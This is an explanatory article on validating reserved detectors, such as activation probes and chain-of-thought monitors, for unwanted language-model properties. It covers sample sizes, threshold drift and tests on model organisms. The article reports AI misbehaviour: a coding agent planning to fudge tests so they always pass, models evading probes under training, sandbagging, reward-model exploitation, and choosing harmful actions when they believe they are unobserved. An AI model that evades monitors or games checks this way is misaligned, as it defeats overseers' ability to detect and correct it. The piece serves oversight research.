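# Checking whether a reserved detector still works without using it up

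## Why a detector is kept in reserve and how it can stop working

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use automatic detectors to score a model or its outputs for unwanted properties, such as lying or a willingness to help with dangerous requests. Some developers and researchers want to keep certain detectors out of training so that their results on the finished model can count as independent evidence. A detector deliberately kept out for this purpose is called a reserved detector. Knowing later that a detector still works is harder than reserving it, because it can fail while nobody is using it, and because checking it can reduce the independence that justified reserving it.

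### What detectors read

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe, a common kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. Researchers find the weights by fitting the probe to labelled examples. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, fitted its harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign completions.

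Probes are appealing because a model's answers may be a poor guide to its internal state. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), much of this work assumes that activations may hold safety-relevant information that is easier to read off than to draw out by questioning. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares testing a model for deceit from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable.

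Other detectors read text. The detector is usually a second language model that reads prompts and answers, or the chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write before they answer. This reasoning can openly describe ways to cheat. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) shows a coding agent noting that the tests covered only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" the problem by making the check return "true" every time.

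Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, describes the trade-off between text monitors and probes. Developers can carry a text monitor from one model to the next without much trouble, but it has no access to what happens inside the model before the output. A probe has that access, needs little compute and adds little delay, but its weights fit the internal geometry of only one version of one model.

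### From scores to verdicts

A detector gives each case a score and flags those at or above a threshold. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 100 true cases, which have the unwanted property, and 1,000 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean cases | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it wrongly flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lower them, so neither means much without the other. A third measure, AUROC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

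The same counts show how much reassurance a pass gives. Clean cases pass 99% of the time and true cases 10% of the time, so a given clean case is 9.9 times as likely to pass as a given true one. If the model changed so that true cases also passed 99% of the time, that ratio would fall to one. The detector would still run and return low scores, but they would carry no information about whether a case was clean or true.

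### The case for holding a detector back

Training a model on a detector's score is one way to make the detector stop working. Testing measures the score and leaves the model unchanged, whereas training adjusts the model's weights to improve the score. The score can improve because the model stops misbehaving, or because it keeps misbehaving while the features of its activations or text that the detector responds to change. Training rewards both equally, so a good score afterwards is weak evidence of good behaviour, however accurate the detector was beforehand.

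Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz turned this argument into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique for analysing that method. He called breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes both and calls the argument entirely right for straightforward training of language models.

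Amodei takes a somewhat milder position. He compares interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, to the test set in machine learning, the examples that researchers withhold from training so that they can measure performance honestly. He says developers should be very hesitant to train production models on interpretability outputs, because doing so destroys the independence of the signal. He adds that they should not consult the signal too often during one production run if they use the results to change the training.

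### The dispute over training on model internals

If probes pick up something that outputs do not show, training on them might teach a model something that output-based training cannot, and a blanket rule against training on probes gives that up. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested whether the trade-off is as bad as the rule implies. Its experiments used probe scores as the only alignment signal, with a second term that kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests. With frozen probes, whose weights stayed fixed throughout, the result was what Mowshowitz would predict. The probe penalty went to zero, while a grader's score for harmful compliance stayed above 0.40 for every model and every type of probe.

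When the experimenters instead kept updating the probes on the current model's activations, harmful compliance fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. Linear probes fitted from scratch on the trained models still reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, against 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, against 0.99. This training might have been expected to damage monitoring more, since it presses against every probe that the refitting produces rather than a single fixed one. The study presents the result as evidence against the categorical view. It agrees with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that both the benefits of training on internals and the risks to the tools deserve more empirical research.

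The result is real but limited. The probes that worked after training were refitted detectors, meaning new probes of the same kind that the experimenters trained on the changed model with labelled examples of harm and dishonesty. An auditor who suspects a hidden property may have no such examples from the model in question. The success of a new probe also doesn't show that an old one, set aside before training began, would still give the right answers. Harmful compliance fell partly because the models produced disrupted text, which made up a large share of the responses to harmful prompts, particularly for one of the two models. The honesty experiment did not have this problem.

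Other writers think the question has no general answer. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. Developers therefore have to choose which measures to use in training and which to hold in reserve, and the reserved ones determine what they can still measure afterwards. An essay from the research organisation Redwood Research, *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, says that researchers could study how to remove misalignment by iterating against detectors, or even training against them, and that this becomes more useful the more robust the detector is.

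For the same reason, Byrnes would make an exception for tools thorough enough to catch every problematic thought, though he considers them a long shot. His other exception is for a hypothetical learning system that stores beliefs and desires separately, as he thinks the brain does. The detector reads the beliefs, but its score trains only the desires, so no training signal directly makes the beliefs harder for the detector to read. He later added the correction that if such a system hits on an evasive plan by chance, the reward will still reinforce it.

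The disagreement is largely about how many detectors a developer can safely train on. Someone who trains on one probe and audits with another depends on the second probe as much as Mowshowitz depends on all of them. Either way, someone has to check whether the reserved detector still works.

### The dilemma, and four routes to failure

A well-behaved model and a broken detector both produce low scores, so a reserved detector that nobody checks may have failed without anyone noticing. Checking it means using it, and a use counts as a query if a person or process can act on the result. If a developer sees a bad result and changes the training in response, some information about the detector has entered the training process. Amodei thinks this leak is much slower than the damage from training on the detector directly, but it accumulates, and with too many queries the detector can lose its value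 as evidence. This is the reason for limiting queries in advance.

Training on a detector is the most direct way to make it stop working, and it can happen by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how Anthropic, by its own report on Claude Mythos, exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function through a technical error. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI had a similar accident, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The models that graded some of its training runs could see the reasoning of the model being trained, and OpenAI found out only when it built an automatic scan and ran it on past runs. Such exposure removes the main reason to trust a monitor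 of written reasoning without checking it, though it doesn't prove that the monitor has failed. According to the Alignment Forum version of the post about Anthropic, it significantly reduces confidence in the reasoning trace.

A developer can also undermine a detector by using it to choose among models, even without training on its score. For example, if a detector passes one bad model in ten, a developer who tests ten bad models has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that passes and releasing it, assuming the results are independent. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that such selection is still far less harmful than training on the score.

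A detector can also stop working if knowledge of it or its test cases reaches the trainers or the model. An engineer who learns which prompts set off a probe may rewrite the training data around those prompts without meaning to defeat the probe. Test cases can also end up in the training data, and the detector may then do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. Duan guarded against this by keeping the data for safety and privacy fine-tuning separate from the monitors' data and by searching for verbatim overlaps, though such a search misses paraphrases.

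The last route is ordinary training, which involves no query. A probe's weights stay fixed while further training changes the activations they multiply. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes together with their thresholds and measured them before and after 16 public model updates unrelated to the probes. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 151 false alarms instead of 10 among the 1,000 clean cases in the table above. AUROC hardly moved in any of the main comparisons, so a developer who checked only how well the probes ranked cases would have missed the problem. Ranking can also get worse. Duan found that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) often left frozen probes markedly worse at telling true cases from clean ones.

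Keeping a detector in reserve prevents people from training on it or using it to choose models, and helps keep its test cases out of circulation. But ordinary training can still make the detector stop working, because the model keeps changing whether or not anyone queries the detector. A developer who has never queried a reserved detector since training began therefore has no grounds for assuming that it still works.

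## Choosing the measure and the number of test cases

A check is useful only if a failed detector would give a different result from a working one. The measure determines which failures the check can detect, and more test cases let it detect smaller ones. A developer should choose both the measure and the number of test cases before running the detector, because someone who has already seen the scores can usually find a measure that makes them look good.

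### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Recall is easy to inflate by flagging more inputs. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) had a language model look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or document so that an AI agent will follow them. Recall ranged from 11% to 93% across four wordings of the request. The wording with 93% recall also flagged 18.9% of the clean prompts, compared with 1.4% for the wording with 11% recall.

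The usual fix is to hold the false positive rate constant. The developer scores a set of clean cases, sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of them exceed it, and reports recall at that threshold. This suits a reserved detector because the developer will use it the same way, with one threshold and a limited tolerance for false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the choice of clean cases. In Fomin's main experiment, linear probes with a shared threshold wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in a dataset of general questions and 17.4% of emails from the energy company Enron. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of one mixture of clean cases will flag a different percentage of another.

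After training, the developer can compute the measure with the old threshold or with a new one set on clean cases from the changed model. The two results can be very different.

### AUROC and d′

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no developer would use. Suppose 2% of clean cases score higher than every true case, and the other 98% score lower than every true case. The detector has a high AUROC of 0.98, but its recall is zero at a 1% false positive rate, because a threshold that strict lies above every true case.

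AUROC also averages over different kinds of true case, so it can be high even when the detector fails on the behaviour the developer fears most. If a detector ranks nine tenths of the true cases above every clean case and does no better than chance on the remaining tenth, its AUROC is 0.95.

The measure d′ (d-prime) comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. It is the distance between the mean score of true cases and the mean score of clean cases, in standard deviations:

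d′ = (mean of true scores − mean of clean scores) / standard deviation

If both groups have normal (bell-shaped) scores with the same standard deviation, d′ determines AUROC. Pick one true case and one clean case at random and subtract the clean score from the true one. Measured in standard deviations, the difference has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent scores add up. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which gives

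AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Recall follows from the same assumption. A threshold with 1% false positives lies 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean, so recall there is Φ(d′ − 2.33).

| d′ | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

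A detector with a seemingly strong AUROC of 0.92 misses nearly two thirds of true cases at a 1% false positive rate. AUROC also barely changes near the top of its scale. Raising d′ from 3 to 4 adds only 0.015 to AUROC but adds 20 percentage points to recall at that false positive rate.

d′ can mislead when scores are not normal or the two groups differ in spread, as may happen with real scores. For example, suppose d′ is 3, with the root mean square of the two groups' standard deviations as the unit. Recall at 1% false positives is then 54% if the clean scores have twice the spread of the true ones, and 89% if the reverse is true. AUROC is 0.983 in both cases.

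The scale of the scores also affects d′. Many probes can output either a probability p or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Switching between them changes d′ but not AUROC, because the ranking of the scores stays the same. A developer who compares d′ before and after training has to use the same scale both times.

### Evaded or degraded

Suppose that before training, clean cases have a mean score of 0 and true cases a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives and about 75% recall. The table shows four ways training could shift the means.

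| | Recall, old threshold | False positives, old threshold | d′ | Recall after resetting to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75% | 1% | 3 | 75% |
| Both means fall by 1 | 37% | 0.04% | 3 | 75% |
| Only the true mean falls by 1 | 37% | 1% | 2 | 37% |
| Only the clean mean rises by 1 | 75% | 9% | 2 | 37% |
| Both means rise by 1 | 95% | 9% | 3 | 75% |

When both means fall by 1, the old threshold misses most true cases, so the model has evaded the detector. True and clean cases are still as far apart as before, so the detector has not degraded, and a new threshold of 1.33 brings recall back to 75%.

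When only the true mean falls, recall at the old threshold is the same 37%, but a new threshold would not solve the problem because the detector has also degraded. Getting back to 75% recall would mean flagging about 9% of clean cases. A developer who looked only at recall at the old threshold could not tell whether they needed a new threshold, which takes minutes to set, or a different detector.

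If only the clean mean rises, the detector has degraded without being evaded. Recall stays at 75%, so the damage shows up only as more false alarms. When both means rise, roughly as in Shire and Kim's worst case, recall improves and d′ doesn't change.

A developer therefore needs recall and the false positive rate at the old threshold, plus either d′ or recall at a new threshold. Experiments have found both evasion with little loss of d′ and larger falls in d′, so resetting the threshold may not be enough.

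Resetting the threshold also requires cases that really are clean. When a finished model's behaviour is in doubt, the developer may have only ordinary outputs, which they assume are harmless. Suppose 5% of these supposedly clean cases have the unwanted property. With a d′ of 3, a threshold that flags 1% of the whole set will catch only about 20% of the true cases, because they make up nearly all of the flagged 1%. A threshold set this way lets through more misbehaviour when the model misbehaves more often.

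### Testing on unfamiliar datasets

Comparing a detector's performance before and after training requires a realistic "before" figure, because a detector may look nearly perfect on the datasets used to build it and never have worked on anything else.

Fomin measured how large this error can be. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. The standard test, five-fold cross-validation, splits the pooled data into five parts and tests the probe on each part after fitting it on the other four. The AUROC was 0.996. Leave-one-dataset-out testing fits the probe on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one. The AUROC fell to 0.912. If the scores of malicious and benign prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, these figures would correspond to recall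 of about 92% and 34% at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

One possible cause of the gap is that the probe learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. This could raise its score because six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because on five datasets that mixed malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower when the probe had not been trained on that dataset. Fomin also switched off 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, in a version of the probe that used more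 interpretable inputs, and AUROC fell by only 0.1 of a point. He does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and none of the seven standard remedies he tried came close to closing it.

Results vary widely around the averages. On Llama, a probe trained without the dataset caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at tool-using agents, but only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. On the smallest Qwen model, recall on InjecAgent was zero. A developer who has validated a detector on one model can't count on it behaving the same way on another.

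For a reserved detector, the developer should run this test before training starts, using the original model, so that it uses no queries on the finished one. Test cases used after training should come from the same sources as those used before. Otherwise, someone who measures 0.996 on familiar data before training and 0.912 on an unfamiliar dataset afterwards would blame training for a weakness the detector already had.

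Fomin's probes classified incoming prompts, and detecting a model's own deception could be easier or harder than that. He adds that leaving out one dataset understates the problem when the remaining datasets were built with similar methods. This is a concern for detectors of hidden misbehaviour, because a few research groups may have built most of the available examples in similar ways. Leaving out all of one group's examples at a time would be a stricter test.

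### Comparing with someone who reads the transcript

A detector can generalise well and still add nothing to what a careful reader would find in the model's text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested for this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviours in a model and runs experiments to find what triggers them.

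CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out behaviours that seem odd. It then makes different edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs in new responses to each version. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

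These experiments supplied questions with known answers. Each question was whether a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. The researchers counted the claim that it would as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had moved the rate by no more than 15. The false claims were plausible because they came from hypotheses that the investigating model had chosen to test.

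A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it saw only the transcript and the claim. In each of the other conditions it could also call one activation-reading tool up to five times. The activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, the natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and the sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. The predictor could not run the edit itself, since that would have revealed the answer. On the 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUROCs were as follows.

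| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result also held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, when the number of tool calls changed, and after repeated attempts to find better instructions.

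The predictors did use the tools. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In detector terms, recall fell by 10 percentage points and the false positive rate fell by 7, while AUROC hardly moved. The tool mostly made Opus more inclined to answer that an edit would have no effect, so either rate alone would have been misleading about whether the tool helped.

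The tool's output contained some relevant information, but the transcript already contained it. In a subset of 952 claims, a judging model found clues supporting the claim for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding the frequency of these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by 0.001.

CHIVE tested general-purpose tools for explaining behaviour, not a probe fitted to one unwanted property. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues note that the same kinds of tools did help in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours, where the planted concept shows up in the activations although nothing in the prompt mentions it. Even on such models, AuditBench found that a tool whose output contains the evidence does not always help an auditor succeed. Karvonen and colleagues add in an accompanying blog post that most case studies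 in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with a model, do not compare the tools with reading transcripts. Without that comparison, they say, it is generally impossible to tell how much extra evidence the tools provided.

A developer could apply the same design to a reserved detector, though CHIVE did not. One reader would judge a set of cases from the transcript, and another would judge the same cases from the transcript plus the detector's score. The second reader needs both because a detector that is no more accurate than a reader with only the transcript may still make different mistakes. If each misses 25% of true cases, and the misses are independent, both miss only about 6%. The set should include cases where the transcript contains little evidence, since the developer reserved the detector for those cases.

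### How many true cases

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that the detector works. If the detector's real miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence.

| True cases tested, no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
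| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the detector misses none of the cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. A single miss raises the number of cases needed to bound the miss rate at 5% from 59 to 93. These are one-sided 95% bounds. Software that reports a two-sided exact 95% interval will give an upper limit of 11.6% for 30 cases with no misses, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side.

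The most common formula for error bars fails completely when a test has no misses. It estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, and with no variation the interval has zero width, so the detector appears perfect with certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes this problem and shows that the formula goes wrong in less extreme cases too. In its simulations with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well near 0% and 100%, or a simple Bayesian calculation. Standard statistical software offers both.

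Showing that a detector has got worse takes more cases than showing that it works, because both measurements are uncertain. For a fall in recall from p₁ to p₂, with separate cases before and after training, the number of true cases in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 90% to 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225, or about 97 cases before training and 97 after.

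| Recall falls from 90% to | True cases needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 680 |
| 80% | about 200 |
| 75% | about 97 |
| 60% | about 29 |

Detecting a drop as large as the one in the worked example, from 75% to 37%, would take only about 23 cases per arm, so small tests can catch large losses. But they can't show that nothing has changed, and a developer who tests 30 cases and finds no significant difference has learned very little about smaller losses.

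Using the same cases for the old and new models can reduce the number of cases needed. A developer can run a fixed set of transcripts through both models and compare a probe's verdicts case by case. Only the cases whose verdict changes count towards the test. If 15% of cases go from caught to missed and none go the other way, about 50 cases are enough. If 20% go from caught to missed and 5% go the other way, about 85 are needed. This works only when the detector can read the same text in both models. If it has to evaluate text that each model generates, the cases will differ and the full number of cases is needed.

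### How many clean cases

Clean cases are usually easier to collect, and measuring a low false positive rate requires many more of them. With 100 clean cases, a 1% rate means one false alarm, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. With 1,000 clean cases and 10 false alarms, it runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. A developer who wants to operate at a 1% false positive rate therefore needs around 1,000 clean cases.

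Even then, the remaining uncertainty also affects recall. In the worked example, moving the threshold so that the real false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1.8% raises recall from about 66% to 82%. A developer who sets a new threshold after training, using a fresh sample of 1,000 clean cases, could therefore see recall change by several points through sampling chance alone. Using the same clean prompts in both arms should reduce this noise where the detector allows it.

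### Test cases from the same model

All these calculations assume independent cases, but tests of detectors often violate that assumption. Many true cases come from model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known unwanted property. A hundred transcripts may come from only five such models. If a detector works on one transcript from a model, it will probably work on others from the same model, so the later ones add less information.

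Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per model and ρ is the correlation between results from the same model. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. With 20 cases from each of 5 models and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 100 cases are equivalent to about 15 independent ones.

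More transcripts from the same five models would hardly help, because however many the developer collects, they can never be worth more than 5 / 0.3, or about 17, independent cases. Taking 5 transcripts from each of 20 models would still give 100 cases, but they would be worth about 45 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this kind of calculation against real evaluation results. One experiment used families of mathematics problems, each made up of variants of one template. The standard deviation of a model's score between draws was 2.65 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.24 points with 100 problems from 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

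The correlation varied widely between benchmarks. It was about 0.74 for problems from the same template and about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository. 100 cases from 5 models would be worth about 7 independent cases at the first value and about 59 at the second. Qiu studied how often models solve problems, so neither figure is an estimate of the correlation for detectors. The 0.3 used here is an assumption, and a developer would have to estimate the real value from earlier tests.

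That estimate can't easily come from the test itself. A common correction resamples whole sources to measure how much the result varies between them. When all 40 coding tasks in Qiu's test came from one repository, the resulting intervals never contained the true score, because a single source shows no variation between sources. Widening the ordinary intervals with a correlation taken from earlier results raised coverage to between 93% and 98% for single-attempt scores. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that the usual correction for clustered questions gave unreliable intervals on small datasets.

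The same problem arises when a developer runs one test case several times and counts every run as new. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), as cited in *evalci* (2026), found that error bars that account for this kind of grouping can be more than three times as wide as the usual ones. An error bar three times as wide corresponds to one ninth as many independent cases.

Clustering also increases the sample sizes given above. With 20 transcripts per model and a correlation of 0.3, showing a fall in recall from 90% to 75% takes about 650 true cases per arm instead of 97, from 33 models. With 5 transcripts per model, it takes about 213 cases from 43 models. Testing the same model organisms before and after further training should reduce these numbers, since lasting differences between the models cancel out, but estimating the reduction requires knowing how much the change itself varies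 from one model to the next.

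## Testing the detector on models trained to hide a behaviour

Measuring a detector's recall requires models known to have the unwanted property, and nobody knows whether the production model has it. Developers can instead use model organisms, which are deliberately trained to have the property. A developer can run the reserved detector on a set of them, count how many it flags and learn something about its recall without scoring the production model.

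The procedure below combines steps from several studies. None of them tested a reserved detector, so the full procedure is a proposal.

### Choosing the behaviours and the starting model

The developer should plant behaviours that the detector is meant to find and that ordinary testing would probably miss. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some, such as flattery, appear in nearly every response, and anyone who chats with the model will notice them. Others depend on the context, which makes them a better test of the detector. For example, one group of models favours Russia's geopolitical interests, but only in policy discussions.

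The developer also has to choose a kind of concealment. AuditBench trained its models not to confess when asked about their behaviour. This makes the work harder for an auditor who questions the model, but it may not affect a probe at all, because a probe doesn't depend on the model's answers. If a probe catches these models, the developer knows that it can find a behaviour the model won't admit to, but still doesn't know how well it would work on a model whose activations had changed in a way that lowers the probe's score.

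A probe fits only one version of one model, so the developer has to train the organisms from a copy of the model the probe will be used on. Organisms built from another model can test the method for making probes, but not the probe itself. The copy should come from the end of training, because tests on organisms made from an earlier version would miss any damage that later training did to the detector.

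### Confirming that the organism has the behaviour

If training failed to plant the behaviour in a model, the detector will correctly pass that model and the developer will wrongly record a miss. The developer therefore needs to test for the behaviour without using the detector. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each of their 56 models through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, and a separate language model graded the responses. All 56 showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

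Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) needed a stricter test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* because a low score alone can't establish that a model is sandbagging, which means scoring below its real ability. The model may have lost the ability during training. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, gave each sandbagging model a password that restored its full performance. With the password, the model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. The password was not allowed to contain any help with the task.

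These tests show what an organism does, but if the detector is supposed to find a goal or motive, the developer also needs evidence about why. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one way to get such evidence. The study concerned reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make all 52 errors, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and then checked whether it also exploited the other five.

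The model also showed the five behaviours left out of its training. Nothing connects adding chocolate to recipes with the other behaviours except the belief that reward models rate them all highly. If the model had only learned 47 separate habits, nothing would have led it to show the other five. The researchers concluded that it had a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. A developer can use the same design for other planted goals by leaving some of their consequences out of the training data and looking for them afterwards. If the model shows only the behaviours it was trained on, the developer should label it as having those behaviours and drop the claim about a goal.

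### Building benign twins

Each organism also needs a benign twin, a model trained from the same copy in a similar way and on a similar amount of data, but without the unwanted behaviour. Otherwise, a detector that responds to any fine-tuning would appear to catch every organism.

Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) used an early version of this design in *Poser*. They fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B, an older Meta model, to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Eighteen always chose the harmless action, and the other 18 chose the harmful one when the prompt suggested that nobody would catch them. Matching every model in one group with every model in the other gave 324 pairs. A detection method had to pick out the misbehaving model in each pair using only prompts to which both models gave the same answer, so that it couldn't succeed just by reading the answers. Some outward differences remained,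 since comparing the two models' confidence identified the misbehaving one in 64% of pairs.

The methods' accuracy ranged from 46%, slightly worse than guessing, to 98%. The best one added random noise to the activations and picked the model whose answers moved furthest towards misbehaviour. Searching the activations for suspicious concepts, the method most like a probe, reached 71%.

Clymer and colleagues rejected another method in the same study even though it scored 100%. It exposed every misbehaving model by adding to the activations a direction meant to represent the belief that it is safe to misbehave. But subtracting the direction worked equally well, so it apparently acted as noise and had nothing to do with the belief. A developer can run a similar check on a probe by reversing its weights or replacing them with random ones. If the organisms still stand out from their twins by about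 as much, the original probe isn't responding to the property it was built to find.

Like AUROC, a result from pairs doesn't show where to set a threshold. A developer with a single production model has no paired model to compare it with, so they need a threshold that works without one.

Taylor and colleagues tested this harder task as a game. One team trained five models, two sandbagging and three benign, and a second team had to identify the sandbagging ones. The benign models could not score more than five percentage points below the original on any test, but they could have harmless oddities such as switching languages. In the first phase, the second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three benign ones. Its deception probes gave the right signal on one sandbagging model, but they also gave false alarms, and the team had trouble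 deciding what a normal score was. With only one team of auditors and ten models across a trial game and the final one, the study was too small to estimate error rates. It does show that benign twins should include some models with harmless oddities as well as ordinary ones.

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a short critical post about deception probes, suggests that benign organisms may score differently depending on how researchers trained them. Organisms can also differ in the length, style or language of their outputs, so a threshold set on twins from one training method may be wrong for another. The developer should have twins for every training method in the set and report the false positive rate for each.

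### Keeping organisms unseen and running the test blind

Building a detector involves many choices, such as which layer to read and how to combine scores across a long answer. Its developers need some organisms to practise on, and those organisms can't also serve as the test. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools. These covered six of the 14 behaviours. Another 12 models shared a behaviour with a practice model, and the remaining 32 had behaviours the developers had not practised on. The main success rates average over all 56. For a reserved detector, reporting only the results on unfamiliar behaviours would be safer, because a second organism with a familiar behaviour is a much easier test.

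Three groups should then divide the work. The first trains the organisms and their twins. The second runs the detector on them without knowing which is which, using a threshold fixed beforehand. The third acts as referee, keeping the answers and comparing them with the scores. Blinding is useful even for a probe, which produces the same number whoever runs it, because people still decide which transcripts to include, what to do with a failed run and whether to try again after a borderline result.

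Taylor and colleagues used a referee and first played a trial game with simpler models, partly to find gaps in the barrier between the teams. They also decided in advance what would count as a clear win. The auditors had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign one at most 50%, with evidence that the referee found clear enough. The auditors were not told their results between the two phases of the final game.

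### What this saves, and how organisms wear out

Running the detector on an organism tests the detector without affecting the production model's training, as long as the people who train that model don't see the results. The test therefore doesn't count as a query on the production model. Knowing which organisms the detector misses could influence the trainers' choices, so the referee should send the results only to the people who decide how much to rely on the detector.

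If benign twins are made from a copy of the finished model, the detector's scores on them can reveal something about that model. When the detector flags most of the twins, either it now gives false alarms or the finished model already had the unwanted property and the twins inherited it. A developer who uses such twins should therefore count their scores as a query. Making the twins from an earlier version would reduce the problem, but they would be a worse match.

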